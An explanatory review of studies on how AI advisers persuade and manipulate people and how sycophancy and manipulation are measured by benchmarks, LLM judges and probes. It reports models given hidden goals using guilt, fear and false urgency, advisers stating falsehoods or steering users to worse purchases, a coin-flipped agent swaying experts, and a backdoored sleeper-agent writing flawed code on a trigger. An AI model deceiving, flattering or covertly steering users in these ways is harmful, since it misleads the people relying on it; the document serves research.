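Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants stated a position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds, and stated their position again. In the finance experiments, for instance, they divided a hypothetical sum (such as $1,000) between a steady fund and a riskier one. They could also act on their final position, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

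The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For about a third of participants, they also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For another third, they gave it the goal but no techniques, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The remaining third read six cards, which also favoured one side, instead of talking to an AI.

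An LLM judge then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- maligning other people or groups;
- making people doubt their environment;
- making people doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both rates cover only public policy, because the researchers had checked the judge's accuracy only on that subject. Some of the replies counted in the 8.8% may have been honest, since an appeal to fear can point to a real danger.

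The model used these cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but it was often no more persuasive. On public policy, both versions generally did better than the cards, with no significant difference between them. In finance, both versions were better than the cards at reversing people's views and getting them to invest their bonus, again with no significant difference between the versions. The manipulative version did better only at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. In health, however, the manipulative version reversed more people's views than the version with only a hidden goal or the cards did, and the hidden-goal version was worse than the cards at strengthening views.

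The eight tactics may add little to a one-sided argument, and they may also partly cancel each other out. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned a group or tried to make them doubt their environment. But these are correlations, the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the model may have appealed to guilt when somebody was already resisting.

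The eight cues leave out most of those that matter for credibility, including fluency, a confident tone and false authority. Both versions of the model presumably wrote equally polished prose, so if polish were the main reason people were persuaded, the two would have produced similar results. The study is therefore good evidence about guilt trips and false urgency, but it provides little evidence about whether polished prose makes people believe wrong answers.

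The measure of efficacy also counts honest persuasion, so it treats someone who moved money because the model explained long-term returns well the same as someone who moved it out of fear. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the effects were largest in finance partly because conversation let people engage with technical details more deeply than the cards did. If so, some of the measured effect came from useful explanation.

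Results in one country didn't reliably predict results in another. Outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit money even though their views strengthened less, so people's behaviour doesn't always change in line with their beliefs.

### Learning whom to trust

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions with right answers and varied how reliable the adviser was. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how confident they were. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

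The AI adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured how often people switched. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, and its instructions allowed it to state falsehoods. Participants had read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically.

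People learned the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third randomly assigned people to receive this feedback or not. It also compared conversations to a message that named an answer as correct without giving reasons. In the fourth, some of the advisers were other participants. The table gives the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the final conversation.

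| Experiment and adviser | Feedback? | Had always been right | Had been right half the time | Had never been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare message | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare message | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
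| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The experiments used different kinds of final question, so comparisons between them are unreliable. In the first two, the participant was very unsure about the final question. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

An adviser that had always been wrong lost much of its influence when people saw the correct answers, but without this feedback its record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, nearly half of the people who had talked to an always-wrong adviser without feedback then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

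Trust in the AI mostly started high and fell when people saw errors. When GPT-5 disagreed with people in their first conversation, 83% switched to its answer. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Feedback therefore worked mainly by giving people reasons to trust the AI less.

People's opinions of an adviser poorly predicted whether they would follow it. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the other two (3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for both), yet they followed all three about equally. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted replies less when they were labelled as AI but were influenced just as much. Participants who had feedback could tell that the always-wrong adviser was unreliable, but not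 why. They thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them.

Arguing for the truth gave the AI a small advantage. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations in which the truth of the adviser's answer did not depend on its record. The AI persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. If we treat these as acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.32 and the criterion (c) is about −0.72. Sensitivity was similar, about 0.3, for people who read explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, so being able to question the AI doesn't seem to have helped people much.

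Whether the advice was true made more difference to people who were confident in their own answer. The estimated advantage of true advice was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this came from confident people whose answers were right, because they were harder to talk out of them. Existing knowledge gives some protection, but people most often ask for advice about things they don't know.

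Across all its conversations, GPT-5 got people to agree more often than human advisers did (83% compared with 65%). Its messages were about four times as long, and it had more knowledge. When arguing for a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations and GPT-5 did in 5%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people gave human advisers less credit for being right because the advisers explained their answers poorly.

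### Did flattery cause the agreement?

Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When an AI adviser disagreed with a participant, flattery was associated with higher odds of success (an odds ratio of 1.55) and appeals to authority with lower odds (0.56). For an adviser that succeeded 60% of the time without either tactic, these ratios would correspond to success rates of 70% with flattery and 46% with appeals to authority.

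The AI adviser chose its tactics during the conversation, partly in response to what the person wrote, so these results don't show that flattery works or that appeals to authority backfire. The AI may have replied "great thinking!" because a participant had just accepted an argument, or cited what physicists believe because a participant kept objecting. The transcripts fit this explanation, since the AI flattered people more when they already agreed with it and appealed to authority more when they did not.

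To check their results, the researchers first analysed all the tactics together, since an adviser that cites authorities may also do other things that fail. Flattery still predicted success (odds ratio 1.83), but citing authorities no longer predicted failure. They then looked only at the adviser's first message, and controlled for the length of the participant's opening message, whether it disagreed or asked probing questions, and whether it was a question or a statement. Flattery in the adviser's first message predicted success even more strongly (odds ratio 2.49).

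The second check makes it less likely that flattery merely followed agreement, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, people who are easy to persuade could also be more likely to open with a friendly, curious message that invites a compliment. GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, so an AI adviser can evidently persuade people without much flattery. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to tell the adviser to flatter a random half of participants to find out whether flattery makes it more persuasive.

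The evidence on authority is even weaker. Appeals to authority appeared in only 6% of conversations, and no participant chose between versions of the same argument with and without an expert's name. Hovland and Weiss's experiment is still better evidence of authority's effect because it randomised the source.

### An adviser with a hidden incentive

An adviser can also have a reason to recommend something bad for the user. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested this in an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI. The decisions were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a fight with a close friend.

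The researchers designed one of the four options in each decision to be the best. The worse options included buying a product that locks the buyer into a subscription and, for emotional problems, blaming oneself. Participants talked to a neutral AI adviser, one with a hidden objective to promote a worse option, or one that had such an objective and also used established influence tactics.

The two advisers with hidden objectives raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. In percentage points, the shift was up to 38 for financial decisions and up to 20 for emotional ones. (Odds make such changes sound larger. A rise from 20% to 58%, for instance, is 38 points and multiplies the odds by about 5.5.)

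Most people still called the two misleading advisers helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% did, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. For emotional decisions, 86.5% and 75.6% did, compared with 87.2%. Someone can reasonably find a conversation helpful and still leave with a worse plan, so these ratings don't prove that nobody suspected anything. But a developer who relied on them would score the misleading advisers fairly well, and could then train a model on those scores.

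The researchers chose which option counted as "best", and people may reasonably disagree about how to handle a quarrel. This objection is weaker for another of the worse options, a product that does not exist. Unlike the choice between two invented funds in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, these decisions included options that the AI had no good reason to recommend.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

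Professional expertise might offer more protection. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment. They wanted to know whether experts still make the decisions that matter when an AI agent does the coding and calculation, as people usually assume (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, 2026).

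The specialists spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate the effect of a farm advisory programme and then recommend expanding or ending it. They faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. Another was whether to assess all the members' farms or only those enrolled in the programme.

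A coin flip decided which option each participant's agent would favour, without the participant's knowledge. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a hidden prompt told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect.

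The agent also had a random preference about the final recommendation, but this had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent may therefore have had more influence through earlier technical choices than by arguing for a conclusion. Influence through technical choices is harder to notice, because a choice between two measures of yield doesn't look like a choice about whether to end the programme.

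The sample of fifty people is small, but a 72-point effect is far too large to be due to chance. KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a minor flaw, but it could hardly have produced such a large effect.

### What the experts said afterwards

When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick's headline says that the experts followed the agent "without noticing".

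That claim is stronger than the figures support. An analyst asked why they measured yield per hectare would naturally give a reason rather than name whoever suggested it, and might do so even if they knew the reason came from Claude. Participants also recalled most of their decisions accurately.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes more modestly that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. This conclusion is easier to defend, and it still describes a problem for anyone who has to review the work. Someone reading these justifications would see sensible reasons from a qualified analyst and have no way to tell that a coin flip had decided the matter. As Turner points out, the code and calculations can be correct while the recommendation depends on a judgment call that the analyst barely considered.

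### Manipulation, deference or reasonable persuasion?

The case for calling this reasonable persuasion is fairly good. The agent argued honestly for defensible options, which is close to how El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion. Neither option was wrong, so the analysts' choices don't count as "over-reliance" (following AI advice when it is wrong).

Deferring to the agent may also have been sensible. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If that comparison is fair, the agent was better than the analysts at much of the task. Following its advice on a question with two acceptable answers would do little harm and save time.

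However, skill at coding is weak evidence about which measure of yield suits a cooperative. More importantly, the analysts did not know that a coin flip had decided which option the agent argued for. An expert's preference between two methods is normally informative because the expert has considered both, but this agent would have argued just as well for the other option if the coin had landed the other way. Its arguments were sound, but anyone who gave weight to the preference itself was relying on an uninformative credibility cue.

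The arguments were also one-sided. Klenk's indifference criterion is a test of whether the aim of revealing reasons explains how a source tries to influence someone. That aim could explain each argument the agent made, but not why it argued for one option rather than the other. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, the hidden preference is itself a mark of manipulation, although it was the researchers who hid it.

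"Manipulation" therefore seems the wrong word for the agent's messages, but the arrangement as a whole misled the analysts about what the agent's preference was worth. Herdağdelen and colleagues say that participants may have been persuaded or may have just gone along, and it is unclear how much of the 86% was due to each. Testing an agent that stated its preference without giving reasons would help to separate the two. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a bare message won over 17% of people and a conversation 42%, so reasons matter, but those people were strongly attached to their original answers. An analyst with no firm view might follow a bare suggestion much more readily.

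The preferences in this experiment were set by coin flips, so averaging the 50 analyses would have cancelled them out. But a commercial model's preference may well be the same for every user. If 50 real teams used one model with one default preference, they might all make the same choice and take their agreement as independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus, including in research meant to check whether AI systems are safe.

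### Is it just the information?

AI may persuade people mainly by supplying information, and cognitive biases may have little to do with it. None of the three large studies shows that psychological tricks account for most of AI's persuasive effect.

The best evidence for this comes from politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Akbulut and colleagues summarise its main result as follows: factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size. They also cite *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which found that AI models persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

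The information account also fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that more guilt and fear often made no difference, and the success of Anthropic's agent with honest arguments. It would also explain why GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisers, who knew less physics.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One possible reason is that a model told to make more claims runs short of true ones. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 10 claims in a conversation, 8 of them true. Told to use as many facts as possible, it makes 25 claims, 16 of them true. The reader now gets twice as many true claims but 9 false ones instead of 2, and accuracy falls from 80% to 64%. If each plausible claim moves the reader by the same amount, the second conversation is two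 and a half times as persuasive.

In this example, false claims only need to be about as persuasive as true ones to a reader who can't tell them apart. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this is roughly the case for people who are unsure about a subject. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations, and these persuaded unsure people nearly as well as the truth did.

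"Information" in this debate therefore means statements that look like facts, whether or not they are true. A reader who can check these statements and changes their mind has responded to evidence, but one who can't check them may be responding to credibility cues, in this case how many statements there are and how specific they sound. Similarly, long explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

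The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. The number of factual claims probably explains a large part of why AI is persuasive on political and factual questions. People's tendency to believe detailed, unchecked claims explains why false claims also persuade them. Whether that tendency is a bias is debatable, since nobody can verify everything and it is sensible to believe a source that is usually right. Jones and colleagues' participants without feedback had little information to judge by. Their mistake was to treat a persuasive explanation as a sign that the adviser knew the answer, which it was not in this experiment.

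Researchers could test the accounts against each other by varying only how many claims are true, keeping the number of claims and the tone fixed. If all the versions were equally persuasive, the accuracy of the claims would not explain their effect. The information account is also weaker for personal matters. Cheng and colleagues' agreeing AI made people feel more justified in a conflict from their own lives, even though it had no facts about the conflict beyond those they supplied.

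### How much of this happens outside experiments

In all these experiments, the researchers had people discuss an assigned topic with an AI. Everyday chatbot use may seldom create the same situation, so it would be a mistake to estimate the overall effect by multiplying the effect of one such conversation by the number of chatbot users.

Suppose a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The policy might seldom come up in conversations about recipes or spreadsheets, and a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't argue insistently.

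Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, and his co-authors Altay and Mercier argued more generally in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They pointed out that making misleading content easier to produce does not create more demand for it, and that there was already far more of it online than people read. They also doubted that better-written or more personalised content would make much difference, partly because persuading people on a large scale is hard.

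Simon's argument is stronger for content that people did not ask for than for answers to their own questions. A propagandist has to win the attention that a chatbot user has already given. Jones and colleagues note that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, and that most of their messages ask for information or practical guidance. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together is in much the same position as the participants in these experiments, unlike a user who comes across an occasional remark about economic policy.

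The topic also matters, and the effects in these studies were largest where people had little knowledge or no strong preference. People usually have some loyalty to their political views and hear about politics from many other sources, which limits how much any one adviser can sway them. They may have no view about how to weight farms in a statistical analysis, so the limits on political persuasion offer little reassurance about questions like that.

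## Benchmarks, automated judges and probes

Experiments with people are too slow and expensive for a developer to repeat with every new version of a model. Akbulut and colleagues needed 10,101 participants to study one model, and research ethics limited how manipulative they could let it be. Developers therefore also want tests that need no participants. The most common is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Some benchmarks use a second language model to play the user, and many use an LLM judge to label the replies. Researchers can also look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity instead of its replies.

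### Counting changes of answer

Some sycophancy benchmarks state a wrong belief in the question and count how often the model agrees with it. Others push back on the model's answer and count how often the model changes it (a "flip").

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a pushback test on 11 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one item, a narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it, and the model has to judge whether this was wrong or acceptable. Claude Sonnet 5 chose "acceptable" all 21 times. The test then goes like this:

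1. The researchers replay the conversation, including the model's own answer.
2. They add one line from the user, such as a fairly confident opinion that the action was wrong, and ask for a final verdict.
3. They replay the conversation again without that line, as a control.
4. The score is the share of verdicts that change with the line, minus the share that change without it.

Sonnet 5 changed its verdict to "wrong" when the user gave that opinion, but kept its verdict in the control. The control is needed because some models change their answers when merely asked again. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answers up to 26% of the time without any pushback.

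Huang and Zhang compared users who state the opposite opinion with users who only question the answer. The table gives the effects, in percentage points, on 240 moral questions for four of the models.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

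Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever gave in to opinions, and Sonnet 5 hardly ever gave in to questions, so a developer who tested with only one kind of pushback could overestimate a model's resistance. Across ten of the models, the two kinds produced almost unrelated rankings (an average correlation of −0.01). Opus 5 showed no detectable change under either.

Moral questions have no answer key, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily an error. Huang and Zhang therefore also used arithmetic problems, where a flip can be a correction. After pushback, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones, and the gap was 51 percentage points when the user stated an opinion. It usually redid the calculation, and at least 84% of the replies with visible working ended on the right answer. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one case it said it was recalculating, showed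 no working, and gave a new wrong value. Judged by flip rate alone, both models would seem sycophantic, although Sonnet 4.6 was mostly doing what a user would want.

Small differences in wording can also change the result. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined the benchmark SycEval. Its developers had reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than after, at rates of 61.75% and 56.52% on mathematics questions. But at the two mildest levels of pressure, the early objection named a specific answer, while the late one only said that the model was wrong. When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to the late objection, models followed the user 14 to 50 points more often. With that difference removed, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. They tested small open models instead of the commercial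 ones in the original study, so their results don't provide corrected figures for the commercial models.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, one model's rate of giving in then rose by 19 points and another's fell by 8. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a gap of a few points between two models on a sycophancy leaderboard may mean very little.

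### Why hard questions matter more

A model can resist pressure because it is hard to influence or because it was very sure of the answer to begin with. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate the two. They gave 56 open models questions with one true and one false option, and defined the model's margin for the truth as

S₀ = ln P(true) − ln P(false)

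where P is the probability the model gives to each option. Pressure towards the false option lowers the margin, and the answer flips if the reduction is larger than S₀.

Suppose the same pressure lowers two hypothetical models' margins by 2.5. The first initially gave the truth a probability of 90%, a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, so it switches to the wrong answer. The second initially gave the truth 99%, a margin of about 4.6, so it still gives the truth a probability of about 89%. The second model looks immune, but the pressure shifted its margin just as much, and it would switch on a question it knew less well.

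De Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made models more robust mainly by increasing this margin. A benchmark of well-known facts can therefore make a model look safer than it is on difficult questions. Huang and Zhang similarly found that a user's stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were divided than on those where it always gave the same answer. For Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten most divided questions and 25.5 overall.

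None of these tests measures how convincing a model is when it is wrong and the user hasn't objected. A model that invents a source for a wrong answer and then defends that answer against every challenge would score very well on flip rate.

### Benchmarks of manipulative behaviour

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. They wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke six such patterns and ran them on 14 models. Three LLM judges labelled the replies. The table shows how often each pattern appeared.

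| Category | What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is | 77% |
| Sycophancy | Even slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | 13% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting itself as a person or something other than a chatbot | 35% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
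| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |

The overall average of 48% doesn't estimate how often chatbots manipulate people, because the prompts were designed to bring out the bad behaviour. It also combines very different behaviours. Claude 3 Opus, for example, was sycophantic in 1% of its replies but showed the user retention behaviour in 84%. The average includes willingness to write misinformation on request, which is a safety problem but doesn't mislead the person who asked. Confident wrong answers and invented experts have no category of their own. Every test is a single exchange, and none records how a person reacted. All the models are from 2024 or earlier.

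While *DarkBench* tests what a chatbot does to its own user, PersuSafety, the benchmark in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), assigns the model a simulated person to persuade. GPT-4o plays this person in conversations of up to 15 turns. The benchmark contains 472 unethical tasks, such as promoting a financial scam, and 100 neutral ones. People check whether the model refused. If it didn't, an LLM judge scores the conversation for 15 tactics in four groups: emotional manipulation, coercive control, deception and exploitation of vulnerabilities. These tactics cover some credibility cues, since one simulated personality is gullible and defers to apparent expertise.

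Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a gap in its safety training. That may be right, but they scored each model's tactics only on the tasks it accepted, so the scores come from different sets of tasks. If Claude accepted mainly tasks whose harm was hard to see, its score isn't comparable with that of a model that accepted nearly everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, so it graded its own conversations.

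PersuSafety doesn't test the ordinary case in which nobody asks the model to persuade. It is useful for studying misuse by scammers, but much less so for studying chatbots that sound confident because they were trained on ratings.

Results from one such benchmark may not carry over to another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, from negotiations to office-style workflows. They ranked the models within each environment by how often each model manipulated, and the average correlation between rankings was 0.055. A correlation between two rankings of only six models is very noisy, but the average over all pairs of environments should have been well above zero if some models were generally much more manipulative than others.

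### Simulated users

Using a language model to play the user makes long conversations easier to test. *CogManip* (2026), for example, covers 1,000 multi-turn scenarios and 15 manipulation strategies. However, simulated users may behave differently from people, which may also change how the model under test behaves.

Akbulut and colleagues tested the same model with both people and simulated participants, which is unusual. The simulated participants discussed public policy with the model and were instructed to show different levels of knowledge and resistance. The table gives the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues.

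| Model's instructions | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal and manipulative techniques | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the person decide | – | 1.9% |

The simulated conversations ranked the two comparable conditions correctly, but their rates were more than twice those with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues say this is probably because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. They also note that they could prompt the model more adversarially without real participants, which may be another reason. A developer who reported only the simulated rates would have greatly overstated the rates with real people.

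Simulated users can also distort sycophancy tests. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared what real people wrote next in recorded chatbot conversations with what simulators wrote at the same point. Real users pushed back more when the assistant challenged a position they had stated as their own. The study's main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less and tended to repeat its request instead. It objected mostly when the assistant's position was incorrect, and sometimes corrected the mistaken view it was supposed to hold. This makes it a poor substitute for a confidently wrong user, the kind a sycophancy test most needs. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users, and the main simulator improved when its prompt limited what it was supposed to know.

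Simulators are worse at predicting what will persuade someone. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed when they read comments from a Reddit debating forum. The six language models it tested changed their simulated beliefs more often than people did, but by less each time, and failed to predict which comments people found convincing.

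*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested models on online debates in which the original poster had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. The models' predictions agreed only slightly with the posters' reports (Cohen's kappa of 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and formatting, and too little to emotional appeals and assertive language. A developer who used them to test credibility cues would probably overestimate the effect of credentials and underestimate that of a confident tone.

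### Checking the judge

An LLM judge typically gets a definition of the behaviour, a few labelled examples and the reply to be scored. The definitions leave room for interpretation. In the definition Akbulut and colleagues used, for example, an appeal to fear involves exaggerating a real danger or making one up, so the judge needs accurate information about how serious the danger is.

To check their judge, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations (about 11 per reply) on 499 model replies from 271 conversations, covering the eight cues. On clear examples that experts had labelled, the judge was right 94.8% of the time, found 93.8% of the cues, and was correct in 92.8% of the cases it flagged.

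Even good figures like these can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. They imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the examples without the cue. If 5% of a model's replies contained a cue, a judge with those error rates would flag 9% of all replies, and almost half of the flags would be false. The rate of false flags in real conversations was probably lower, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of replies when the model was told only to help. But one-sided arguments are harder to classify than helpful replies, so some of the 8.8% flagged in the hidden-goal condition could still be false alarms.

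The judge did much worse on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Its accuracy against two human labellers was 57.3%. Akbulut and colleagues found that experts agreed more with the judge than with the lay labellers, and suggest that the judge had learned a more stable standard. However, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.05 between experts and lay labellers, which is so low that it is hard to say what the right labels were. Part of the problem is that the concept of manipulation is itself unclear, which a better judge wouldn't fix.

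Automated judges do better when they only have to recognise an answer. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 replies from their sycophancy test. The automated judge agreed with the majority label (kappa of 0.70) about as well as the people agreed with each other on average (0.63).

Judges may also favour certain models. In *DarkBench*, the Gemini judge rated brand bias in Gemini's replies as less deceptive than the GPT and Claude judges did. Kran and colleagues used three judges partly to expose such differences, but comparing them doesn't reveal a bias that all three share.

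### Can a judge detect false authority?

Deference to authority is probably one of those shared biases. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in medicine, law and mathematics, and added a line saying that someone endorsed a particular answer. With no endorsement, a version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly. When a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, its accuracy was 52%. When a board-certified physician did, its accuracy fell to 19% and the model became more confident.

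Some of their results are less clear. Several models scored close to chance before any endorsement, and a few did better after a wrong one, which suggests that their answers were unstable for other reasons.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a note that a "verified source" gave a different answer. The note changed between 45% and 88% of the right answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. It did not make the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, more likely to give the wrong answer.

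It is less certain how much of this is due to authority. In experiments by De Marez and colleagues, an expert's endorsement flipped 55% of right answers, but a random person's flipped 46% and a user who was "very sure" flipped 47%. When the user claimed to be a professor but endorsed no answer, fewer than 1% flipped. So most of the effect came from someone naming an answer, and expertise added less.

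Deference is also often sensible. When the physician in Mammen and colleagues' experiment endorsed the right answer, DeepSeek's accuracy rose to 92%. A model that ignored experts would be worse at most tasks, including searching the web. But deference becomes a problem when developers use such a model to judge false authority. Suppose an answer gives a wrong drug dose and attributes it to a cardiologist. If the attribution makes the judge more likely to accept the dose, the judge will miss the error for the same reason a patient would. These studies tested models that were answering questions, not judging other models' answers, so the size of the problem in actual judges is unknown, but there is no obvious reason they would be unaffected.

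An LLM judge can reliably detect that an answer about a drug dose mentions a cardiologist, because this doesn't require knowing the correct dose. To decide whether the appeal to authority is false, the judge needs the correct answer or the cited document. Developers can also have the judge score the same answer with and without the expert's name. If the score changes, the name is influencing the judge's score.

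Training a judge to resist sycophancy may not help with this. Kumar and Chopra identified patterns in the models' internal activity linked to endorsements by a source and by a user, then removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern made the model follow wrong sources 70 points less often and wrong users 17 points less often. Removing the user pattern reduced these rates by 11 points for sources and 42 points for users. A model can therefore learn to resist users' wrong claims and still accept whatever a search result describes as verified.

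### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. Unlike a judge, it doesn't depend on how the reply is worded. In principle, it could detect that a model represents a statement as false even when the statement reads well.

The best-known success involved a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write subtly flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic built the probe by comparing the model's internal activity for the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was a helpful AI. The difference defined a direction, and they measured how far the model's activity lay along it for each new reply. This separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.3% (guessing gives 50%).

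Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model's errors after RLHF. They replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and searched for the best settings, but the probe did little better than guessing.

This is probably because the two kinds of error leave different traces in the model. The sleeper agent had learned two modes of behaviour and a trigger that switched between them, so a probe could succeed by detecting the mode alone. Ordinary training creates no such switch. A model that has learned to write programs that pass simple tests may process its right and wrong programs similarly. It may also be unable to tell that a program is wrong, and so have no internal sign of the error.

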